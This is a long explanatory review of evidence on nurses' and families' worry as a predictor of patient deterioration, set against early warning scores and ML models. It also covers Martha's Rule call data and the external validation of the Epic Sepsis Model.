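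The charge nurses may have scored sicker patients than average, which would make agreement by luck less likely. If one in ten of the patients they scored seemed to be deteriorating, luck alone would produce 82% agreement, and 93% would be fairly good. Without that proportion, the study doesn't establish that two nurses would worry about the same things in the same patient. A worry score that depends heavily on who is on duty would still be useful to a doctor who knows the nurse, but harder to use in an algorithm.

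### The Dutch indicators, with and without vital signs

In *Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients*, Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016) tested whether worry adds anything to a warning score for the same patients. They studied trauma, vascular and abdominal surgery wards in a 500-bed teaching hospital. Once per shift, and whenever they felt worried, nurses recorded whether they were worried and which of nine signs they saw. The nine signs are the indicators from the 2015 review, except for the tenth, knowing without a reason. The researchers called the list the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) and linked it to routine vital signs.

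Of 3,522 patients, 102 (2.9%) had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care or died unexpectedly. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| Nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score from vital signs | 0.86 |
| Indicators plus worry | 0.87 |
| Indicators plus early warning score | 0.91 |

The nurses' observations predicted deterioration about as well as the vital signs, and the two together did better than either. The early warning score alone ranked a patient who deteriorated below one who didn't in 14% of random pairs. Adding the nine indicators cut that to 9%. Worry added little once nurses had recorded their reasons for it, which suggests that a checklist can capture most of what is useful in it, or that worried nurses usually find an indicator to tick.

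AUROC probably understates how well worry alone performs here. The AUROC of a signal with only two values is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. An AUROC of 0.81 could mean that nurses worried about 70% of the patients who deteriorated and 8% of the others, which is a likelihood ratio of nearly 9. A warning score has many levels, so its AUROC also benefits from ranking patients whom a two-value signal would group together.

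The study excluded patients who lacked mental capacity and those who were not native speakers. These patients are the least able to tell a nurse they feel unwell, so the checklist may work less well for them. The study also excluded patients whom doctors had already decided not to send to intensive care.

Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing early signs of deterioration*, then divided the same patients by early warning score. Among patients whose vital signs had changed only slightly, nurses had recorded worry and the nine indicators significantly more often in those who later had an event. This is the best evidence from the Dutch wards that nurses' worry helps when the score is reassuring. But because deterioration is so rare in this group, worry could still produce many false alarms.

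The Dutch outcomes have the same circularity as those at the Mayo Clinic, since 97 of the 102 events were transfers and the other five were deaths. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) found that more than half of the calls nurses made after worrying led to necessary interventions. This suggests that the worry was justified, but it also means that some patients improved because of it.

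*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that a worry checklist could also help identify surgical patients who went on to have events while wearing wireless monitors. Nurses often worried about these patients because the patients said they felt worse, a sign that only two of the 18 studies in the 2015 review had mentioned.

### A Belgian test of intuition against NEWS

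Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024), in *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, reported the largest advantage for nurses over a warning score. Their scale has nine items that a nurse can judge by looking at and talking to the patient, such as a staring gaze, lethargy or altered skin colour. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2, and a total of 5 or more is a warning. On six wards of a 350-bed hospital near Brussels, the scale flagged nine of the ten patients who died, had a resuscitation call or went to intensive care unexpectedly within 24 hours, while a NEWS of 5 or more flagged three. The scale's specificity was 92.7%, compared with 97.4% for NEWS.

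Haegdorens and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which counts a tool's true alarms and subtracts a penalty for its false ones. The penalty depends on how many patients a team would be willing to review to find one true case. If the team would review ten, each false alarm subtracts one ninth of a true alarm. Among 313 patients, the intuition scale produced 9 true alarms and 22 false ones, so its net benefit is (9 − 22/9) / 313, equivalent to finding about 21 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. NEWS produced 3 true alarms and 8 false ones, for a net benefit of about 7 per 1,000.

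But these results rest on ten events, and the 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of nine out of ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The nurses also did not score every patient. They completed the form at admission "when possible", or later if they were worried, and the analysis used one form per patient. If worry prompted many of the forms, the sample contains too many obvious cases. Two details suggest this may have happened. Ten of the 313 patients had an event within 24 hours, a rate of 3.2%, which is more than four times the transfer rate at the Mayo Clinic. And 28 of the 31 patients whom the scale flagged were planned admissions, compared with a quarter of the others, although we would usually expect emergency patients to be sicker.

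A rapid response team visited 21 of the 31 flagged patients within a day, so here too the nurses' concern could help cause a transfer.

Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, criticised the scale's earlier validation study on other grounds. They wrote that the scale doesn't define the difference between "present" and "very present", and that changes in skin colour are harder to see in Black patients. They also criticised the Worry Factor for giving nurses no clinical cues to guide their score.

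### Clinicians and algorithms on the same patients

The Dutch and Belgian comparisons used simple scores based on vital signs. Modern monitors use far more data, which leaves less for clinicians to add. In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network, trained on 22,361 earlier admissions, with clinicians at a Toronto hospital. The hospital had no warning system running, so alerts could not influence the clinicians' predictions. On weekdays over four months, a research assistant asked nurses, residents and attending physicians which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. This gave 3,374 predictions about 960 admissions, 61 of which ended in death or included intensive care.

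The AUROC was 0.77 for the model and 0.64 for the clinicians. But the clinicians gave yes-or-no answers, which limits their AUROC in the same way as it did for worry on the Dutch wards. The model also had an advantage because its score was its highest risk estimate from the previous 48 hours, while each clinician's answer came from a single moment. On the F1 score, which is high only when sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high, the clinicians and the model were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.32. Among the clinicians, nurses scored lowest, at 0.27, compared with 0.38 for residents and 0.37 for attending physicians. The question may have put nurses at a disadvantage, because a nurse who is good at noticing that a patient looks wrong at 6 pm is not necessarily good at forecasting the whole stay.

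Clinicians and the model mostly worried about different patients. Of about 88 patients whom either rated high risk, they agreed on only 11.

| Who rated the patient high risk | Died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Both | 60.0% |
| Model only | 34.8% |
| Clinician only | 26.5% |
| Neither | 3.7% |

Clinicians flagged about a third of the patients who deteriorated, and the model flagged a quarter. Combining their alerts raised this to 49%, and a third of the combined alerts were correct.

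Based on these figures, a clinician's flag had a likelihood ratio of about 7 among patients whom the model rated low risk. This probably reflects some real knowledge that the model lacked, though the clinicians were also free to act on their concern. The model's ratings may also have reflected some of the clinicians' knowledge, since its inputs included whether staff had recently measured each vital sign or blood value.

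Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, ran a similar comparison at an American teaching hospital with interns, doctors in their first year of training. At the end of the day shift, each intern estimated the percentage chance that each patient would need a rapid response call or intensive care within 24 hours. The study compared these estimates with the Rothman Index, a commercial score based on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' routine assessments. In 1,874 patient-days with 35 deteriorations, the interns' estimates had an AUROC of 0.70 and the index 0.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.78 according to the paper's results, or 0.75 according to its abstract.

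Among patients whom the index did not rate high risk, the interns' high-risk rating had a likelihood ratio of about 3. On the hypothetical ward, where 2 of the 893 unflagged patient-shifts include a deterioration, a ratio of 3 would raise the chance of deterioration from 0.2% to 0.7%, and a ratio of 7 to about 1.5%. In Toronto, when only the clinician was concerned, the concern proved right about one time in four, mainly because the outcome covered a whole hospital stay and so was much more common.

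*Data vs. Intuition*, by Edelson, Carey and colleagues, found no gain from adding nurses' judgement to eCART, an automated score built from 27 vital signs and laboratory values. The study examined 14,265 ward patients treated between 2019 and 2021. When eCART rated a patient high risk, the nurse recorded whether the patient was "stable/expected" or "managing instability". Of the patients labelled unstable, 12.1% deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0% of those labelled stable. The label alone had an AUROC of 0.56 for deterioration in the next 24 hours, and adding it to eCART lowered the score's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75.

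This result counts against using a quick two-way label to sort alerts, but it is weak evidence about worry. Nurses labelled patients only after eCART had flagged them, so the study could not test whether nurses notice patients whom eCART misses. A nurse who calls a patient "expected" may also be very worried about him. A well-fitted model should be able to ignore a useless input, so the fall of 0.03 probably comes from how the researchers combined the label with eCART.

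| Study | Form of judgement | Judgement alone | Score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douw and colleagues | Nurses, nine indicators | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Arnold and colleagues | Interns, 0 to 100% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Verma and colleagues | Nurses and doctors, yes or no | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Edelson and colleagues | Nurses, two-way label | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Adding human judgement raised the AUROC in the two studies that recorded it in detail and lowered it in the two that recorded only a yes or a no. The fall in Toronto is partly an artefact of the researchers turning the model's graded risk into a yes or no before combining it with the clinicians' answers. The combination still found more of the deteriorating patients. Four studies with such different designs can't prove the pattern, but it is consistent with the loss of accuracy at the Mayo Clinic when the researchers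 merged levels of worry. None of the four had nurses grade their worry about every ward patient without seeing the results of a monitor as strong as eCARTv5. A study that did this would best show what nurses can still add.

### Worry without a form

Scoring worry this way takes work. Mayo nurses completed about 63 forms for every potential deterioration they flagged. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer concern from what staff already do. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* used the messages that hospital teams send each other. A model based only on these messages performed modestly compared with the Epic Deterioration Index, but combining the two worked better than either alone.

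Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, measured nurses' worry by how often they charted observations, on the theory that they check more often on patients who worry them. A warning system called CONCERN, which has done well in a randomised trial, uses the same idea. Wan and colleagues used records from 63,285 intensive care admissions to try to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. The MEWS and the charting counts each had an AUROC of 0.67, and together they reached 0.71. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, rose from 12% with MEWS alone to 26% with both. However, nurses watch intensive care patients far more closely than ward patients, and frequent charting may reflect a doctor's order for hourly checks rather than a nurse's own worry.

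## Letting concern alone summon help: rapid response calls and Martha's Rule

In hospitals with a worry criterion, a nurse can call a rapid response team to the bedside on the basis of worry alone, and English hospitals now give patients and relatives a similar power. Hospitals record these calls, so there is a good deal of evidence about what happens after them. The records don't include the times when someone was worried but did not call.

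### Calls that nurses make on worry

Gentil and colleagues examined 4,634 rapid response calls at a private hospital in São Paulo in 2021 and 2022. Nurses cited worry in 66% of them. In 27%, worry was the only reason, so no vital sign had crossed the hospital's calling limits.

| Reason for the call | Calls | Went to intensive care | Had a procedure | Had laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% | 17% | 43% |
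| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 1,797 | 37% | 25% | 59% |
| Worry only | 1,263 | 40% | 17% | 55% |

Two in five of the patients in the last row went to intensive care, so the nurses were not wasting the team's time. Gentil and colleagues suggest that calling the team because of worry may also reduce the need for intensive care, because the transfer rate was lower than after calls for vital signs alone. They accept that their design can't establish this. A simpler explanation is that patients whose vital signs hadn't crossed a limit were less ill.

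The regression analysis is inconclusive. It found a 57% lower likelihood of transfer after calls made on worry alone, but the unadjusted rates were close, at 40% for those calls and about 43% for all others. The regression also adjusted for the drugs, procedures and tests that followed the call, and adjusting for later events can produce a difference unrelated to the call itself.

Patients in "worry only" calls could still have abnormal vital signs. A patient breathing 27 times a minute with a pulse of 125 is just within the hospital's limits of 28 and 130 but scores 5 on NEWS2. Some of the 1,263 calls are therefore evidence only that nurses do better than separate limits on each vital sign.

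The share of calls that cite worry varies widely between hospitals. In *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality*, which covered 3,841 patients who went to intensive or step-down care after a call, staff cited worry for 64.2% and gave it as the sole reason for 22.2%. In *Vital Signs Predict Rapid-Response Team Activation Within Twelve Hours* (2016), staff concern was the reason for only 2.7% of 474 calls. Much of this gap probably comes from how the hospitals recorded calls. The percentages in the 2016 study add up to 100, so each call was recorded under one reason, and a call from a nurse worried about a breathless patient would have been counted under "respiratory distress". All 474 patients had also arrived from the emergency department within the previous 12 hours, so their nurses had little time to learn what was normal for them.

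### When the vital signs are normal

The Dutch surgical wards provide a cleaner test, because nurses there recorded whether they were worried with every set of vital signs. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* covers 46,571 sets from one year, of which 18,727 were normal. Nurses expressed worry at 605 of the normal sets (3%). They called the attending physician 62 times, and more than half of those calls led to necessary interventions.

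At least 32 patients with normal vital signs therefore got treatment they needed because a nurse was worried, and this took fewer than two phone calls per patient treated. Each call went to one doctor rather than a whole team, which makes sense for a patient with a reassuring score because it takes less staff time.

But nurses called about only one worry in ten, presumably the ones that troubled them most, so the high yield reflects both their worry and their judgment that it was worth a call. If the hospital had required a call for every worry, the yield would very likely have fallen. Nobody knows how many of the other 543 worries would have led a doctor to find a problem, and the researchers could not determine whether nurses overused medical help.

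### Why nurses hold back

Some nurses who don't call have rightly judged that they can manage, but others hold back even though they want to call. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses from medical wards at a teaching hospital in Ontario. All six knew that worry, with or without abnormal findings, was a legitimate reason to call the rapid response team. They still rarely called without asking a trusted colleague first, and they liked to take blood, start a drip and finish a full assessment before involving anyone.

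Several nurses were afraid of being wrong. A junior nurse feared that the team would arrive and find something she could have managed herself. Others held off because they had heard the team paged to another ward and assumed it was busy. At this hospital the operator may announce a call over the loudspeakers, so a nurse who calls about a vague unease risks having the whole building hear the call.

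Hierarchy makes the decision to call harder once a doctor has seen the patient. One nurse asked whether calling after the doctor had told her to do nothing meant "going behind your back". Another said that calling at that point means claiming that a nurse's skills are better attuned to the patient than the doctor's assessment. Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite earlier research in which physicians took a call to the team as a sign that they couldn't manage their own patient.

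Six volunteers can't show how common any of this is. The interviewer also worked on the hospital's rapid response team. Three of the participants knew this, which may explain why they spoke so warmly of the team.

Other studies describe similar obstacles. Stayt and Treacy, in *Factors that influence recognition and response to adult patient deterioration*, reviewed 13 studies, which they rated as weak to moderate in quality. In one, nurses who were concerned about a junior doctor's handling of a deteriorating patient did not consistently go to a more senior doctor. In another, staff who had detected deterioration followed the correct escalation procedure in only 23% of cases.

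Doctors in these studies wanted objective findings, while nurses offered observations such as that a patient was unusually quiet. An early warning score gives a nurse the objective finding she needs when her patient scores 7, but it may make a doctor harder to persuade when the patient scores 1, since the doctor can now point to the chart. Stayt and Treacy describe a study in which nurses used the score to escalate their concerns but felt they had no further responsibility once they had reported it. Doctors in the same study felt under pressure to treat patients with high scores even when the treatment wasn't essential.

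Hospitals can lower these barriers. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* (2011) describes a hospital that told staff to call for any appropriate degree of concern, regardless of vital signs and without fear of reprisal. The Ontario nurses said they found it easier to call again after team members told them they had been right to call.

### Martha's Rule

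Relatives often know a patient better than any nurse, but for most of the history of rapid response teams they could not call one. In England this changed because of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis in hospital. Newswav's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals* reports that her parents raised concerns several times and staff did not act on them. She died in 2021. Two years later a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

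Martha's Rule has three components, which NHS England's *Martha's Rule* sets out:

- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way.
- Any member of staff who is concerned about deterioration and isn't getting a response can ask a different team for a review, at any time.
- Patients, families and carers can do the same, by calling a number that the hospital advertises.

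A Martha's Rule call brings a rapid check for deterioration. News reports often describe the rule as a right to a second opinion, but NHS England distinguishes the two because a second opinion concerns a diagnosis or a treatment plan. The scheme began at 143 hospital sites in May 2024 and expanded to the remaining acute sites from April 2025. The standard NHS contract requires trusts to have all three components in place by 31 March 2027.

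Between September 2024 and May 2026, hospitals received 16,160 calls, and families and carers made 72% of them. Reviewers classed 4,986 calls (31%) as acute deterioration. Of these, 2,965 led to a change in treatment, including 664 transfers. The total had passed 19,000 by July 2026, when hospitals received a record 1,678 calls (Healthcare Today, *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es*, 2026).

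NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the 574 transfers recorded by that month. The largest category was referral to a specialist or a specialist ward. Only 200 transfers were to intensive or high-dependency care, so this was the main outcome of about one call in 67.

The March figures also divide the calls by who made them.

| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration |
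|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff were right about twice as often as families, as expected of people who see sick patients every day. But the staff line is for concerns that colleagues have not answered, so in each of the 1,153 deteriorations reported through it, a staff member saw the problem and felt unable to get a response through the usual channels.

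### What the counts leave out

NHS England describes the figures as early evidence that the rule is saving lives. That may be true, but the counts can't establish it because they have no comparison group. If a daughter phones at 3 pm and her mother goes to intensive care at 4, the transfer is counted as a result of the call, even if the ward doctor would have sent her at 5 anyway. The earlier transfer might have saved her life or made no difference. A reviewer who knows that a family is alarmed may also be readier to class a case as deterioration. In 42% of the calls that reviewers classed that way, the outcome was advice with no change in care.

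Between June 2025 and May 2026, 82% of the deterioration calls concerned patients whose early warning score would not have triggered escalation. People use Martha's Rule when they feel that nobody is responding, and a patient with a high score has usually had a response already. The percentage would therefore be high even if scores caught nearly every deterioration, so it does not measure the share that scores miss.

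Many low-scoring patients did need a change in care. In the March data, 1,816 deterioration calls concerned patients whose last score would not have triggered escalation. Of these, 14% led to a transfer and 55% to another change in treatment. Of the 439 calls where the score would have triggered escalation, 21% led to a transfer, so a high score still identified sicker patients. In those cases, it seems that the score had flagged the patient but the hospital's response had not reassured the person who called.

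Hospitals also don't count the patients for whom nobody called. There were 1,180 calls in March 2026, or roughly one for every 1,300 hospital admissions, based on about 1.5 million admissions a month in England. Most deteriorating patients get help in the ordinary way without a call. Others have no visitors, don't speak English or have never heard of the number, and they are missing from the data. Children under 16 made up a smaller share of the deterioration calls than of inpatients. No one can calculate the sensitivity of family concern from these records, because nobody knows how many worried relatives didn't call.

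Hospitals started at different times, so researchers might have learned more by comparing deaths and cardiac arrests at the first 143 sites with those at sites that hadn't yet begun. But the early sites had volunteered and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Complaints and waiting times

Martha's Rule also adds to the workload of the staff who carry out the reviews. NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires a reviewer who has the skills to assess deterioration and is not directly responsible for the patient's care. This is often a critical care outreach nurse, who has sick patients elsewhere.

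One such nurse wrote anonymously in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) that their hospital had run a similar service, Call for Concern, for six years. It received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a relative's condition. Now that Martha's Rule is well known, more callers want to complain or ask about waiting times. The nurse supports the rule but wants clearer expectations, separate routes for other problems, and support for staff who take difficult calls.

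National figures are consistent with this account. According to Social Care Today's *Over 500 patients received urgent care under Martha's Rule* (2026), 4,047 (33%) of the 12,301 calls made by February 2026 identified deterioration. Subtracting these figures from the May totals leaves 3,859 calls over three months, of which 939 (24%) identified deterioration. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing its reports in this way, and hospitals may have revised earlier entries, so the size of the fall in this percentage is uncertain.

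Even so, the extra calls helped detect more deteriorations, about 313 a month compared with an average of 225 a month until February. Making a signal more sensitive usually also produces more false alarms.

In response to the complaint about scope, NHS England says that calls about things other than deterioration also help patients. By May 2026, 4,208 of these calls had dealt with clinical concerns, such as a delayed scan or a problem with medication, and 4,107 had helped with communication or discharge planning. In the March data, 11% of these calls were about purely non-clinical concerns. But a call about discharge planning can be worth answering without needing a critical care nurse, and the outreach nurse is asking for better routing of such calls.

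The average workload looks modest so far, with July's record coming to about eight calls for each of the 221 sites. But a few hospitals could still be very busy, and a call takes longer when the caller is angry.

The balance could change in emergency departments. *Implementation of Martha's Rule in emergency departments* (TRFT Library & Knowledge Service, 2026) reports that NHS England wrote to hospitals on 21 September 2026 about its plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments. Healthcare Today gives the deadline as March 2028. A pilot in seven trusts ran from September 2025 to March 2026 without extra clinical staff, and some calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care. But the trusts received only 69 calls in total, about ten each, which is too few to show how a department would cope once posters are up in a waiting room full of people who have been there for hours. The government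 had already announced an extension to maternity services in June, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

An interim evaluation at three trusts reported that patients, families and staff felt more confident about raising concerns, but that workforce capacity was among the remaining difficulties, according to a summary in *Martha's Rule* by Healthcare Conferences UK, which sells conferences on implementing the rule. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* describes a three-year study that began in July 2026 and will cover workload, patient outcomes and inequalities.

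### Asking every parent

Helplines depend on people calling them, but staff at Monash Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, asked about concerns directly. From 2020, nurses and doctors in the emergency department and children's wards had instructions to ask the accompanying adult, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before every set of vital signs after triage (InSight+, 2025). They entered the answer in the electronic record and escalated the child's care if the worry was about deterioration.

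Mills, Lin and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* in 2025. The results covered 73,845 emergency department presentations between November 2020 and December 2022. Staff documented at least one answer for 24,239 children, and 4.7% of the 189,708 answers expressed concern about deterioration, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025). That is about 8,900 answers, which a hospital could plausibly follow up over two years.

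Parents' concern was still strongly associated with intensive care admission and mechanical ventilation after adjustment for abnormal vital signs and other variables, according to the paper's summary in HIFA's *Caregiver concern for clinical deterioration in children* (2025). So parents' answers carried information that the vital signs did not. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* reports that concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any single abnormal vital sign was. But outperforming each vital sign separately is easier than outperforming a score that combines them, and fever or crying can push a child's pulse and breathing out of the normal range without serious illness.

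Newswav's *Parents' intuition more likely to predict child's critical illness* reports that parents' concern came before abnormal vital signs in 19.3% of the 1,900 cases where the researchers had the timing of both. In the rest, the vital signs were abnormal earlier or at the same time. The early warnings are still valuable when the alternative is waiting for the next round of measurements.

As with nurses' worry, concern could help cause the outcome it predicted, because staff who heard a parent say yes were supposed to act on it. Two thirds of the presentations also have no documented answer, although staff were told to ask every time. If they asked more often when a child looked ill, the children with answers were sicker than the rest. Still, according to Don't Forget the Bubbles, a website for paediatricians, very few of the studies in an earlier review of children's early warning scores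 had separated parents' concern from the other items, so its contribution to the score was usually unknown.

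## Testing the algorithms at new hospitals

A worried nurse or parent responds to the patient in front of them, while an automated monitor bases its score on patterns in the records of earlier patients, often at other hospitals. Those patterns may not hold at a new hospital. External validation measures any resulting loss of accuracy by testing the model on patients, or at hospitals, that its developers did not use.

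The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of American hospitals use, trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released the model in 2018 and told customers its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals had it.

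### The Michigan test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

The researchers counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The model alerted in 6,971 hospitalisations. Across all hospitalisations, sepsis developed in 2,552, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709. In the other 6,128 hospitalisations with an alert, the patient did not develop sepsis.

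| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). It also alerted for 17% of the patients without sepsis, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which is very low for a signal that interrupts someone.

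Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis even if they had responded only to each patient's first alert, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they had re-evaluated patients every time the score passed 6, to find sepsis that would develop in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one case.

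### The 183 patients

The researchers also worked out what the model could have added to clinicians' own efforts. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% had received them in time, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. These figures give a second table, in which the numbers for patients without an alert are approximate.

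| | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,685 | 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about 66% of the patients with sepsis in time. If all 183 alerts had led to prompt treatment, they would have treated 73% in time, or one extra patient for every 38 alerts. The model flagged 39% of the patients whom clinicians treated in time but only 21% of those they did not, so it did worse with the patients for whom staff most needed help.

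Epic's sepsis model found 183 of the 867 or so patients with sepsis whom clinicians did not treat in time, or 21%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers as writing that the model found "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", but the 7% is 183 as a share of all 2,552 patients with sepsis.

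Epic drew the opposite conclusion from the same number. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is possible, but only if the alerts came early enough and staff still took them seriously when seven in eight were false.

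Epic objected mainly to the threshold. It said that a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, that attending physicians and nurses should use a higher threshold, and that each hospital needs to tune the threshold before turning the model on. A higher threshold would have reduced the 6,128 false alerts, but it would also have raised the number of missed cases above 1,709. The AUROC of 0.63 would have stayed the same because it covers every possible threshold.

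### When sepsis begins

A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures is that the two sides were predicting different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its starting time as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

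Suppose the bowel surgery patient's organs begin to fail at 10 pm, the model alerts at 3 am, and a doctor orders antibiotics at 4 am. The alert is an hour early by Epic's definition but five hours late by one based on organ failure. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He also said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was over definitions.

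Epic switched to the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis when it released a revised model in 2022. This international consensus definition requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. The definition appeared in 2016, after Epic's training data ended but two years before the company released the first model.

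Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis to see how much the choice of definition affects the model's measured performance.

| Definition | Cases | AUROC |
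|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Based on Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and scores were identical, so the difference of 0.09 came entirely from the labels. Michigan's result was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's. A change of definition could account for much of that gap, though probably not all.

### Differences between hospitals

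The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals that tested it in the same way. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

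The nine hospitals belonged to one network, so differences in software or in the definition of sepsis are less likely to explain the variation. But the study can't show which of the three features matters, because it covered only nine hospitals and the features tend to occur together. A large cancer centre also has more infections and more patients with several illnesses.

Emergency departments see many healthier people, so they ought to suit the model better. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it on all 145,885 adult encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Clinicians saw alerts in 7,183 encounters, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, a positive predictive value of 31%. Sensitivity was 41%. An alert had a likelihood ratio of about 12, far above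 Michigan's 1.9.

Much of that advantage disappears when timing is taken into account. Half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Part of the delay may be because the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, Ostermayer and colleagues report 550 correct alerts, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%.

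The reported sensitivity is probably too high because the calculation divides 550 by 3,730 patients, leaving out the 1,703 who had sepsis and an alert, but not in the six hours before sepsis. Dividing by all 5,433 patients with sepsis gives 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1,126 alerts in those six hours, about twice the 550, so both the reported sensitivity and the 10% are uncertain.

Ostermayer and colleagues think racial differences most likely contributed to the poor results, since about 85% of the patients were Hispanic or Black. Their data give little support for this. Sepsis was about equally common across racial groups, and they did not report the model's accuracy for each group.

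### The revised model

The revised Epic model is clearly better than the original, and researchers have been able to test it even though it is more complex. It uses boosted decision trees, like eCARTv5, instead of a regression formula with fixed weights, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. An editorial that accompanied the Michigan study had warned that hospitals might find more complex models impossible to check for themselves.

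The largest test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study. The new study covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained the updated model locally. The original model ran in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The updated model had the following results, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

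| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Score needed to catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

At Michigan, the revised model alerted for 17% of the patients without sepsis, the same share as the original in 2021, but it caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but more false alerts per true alert than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

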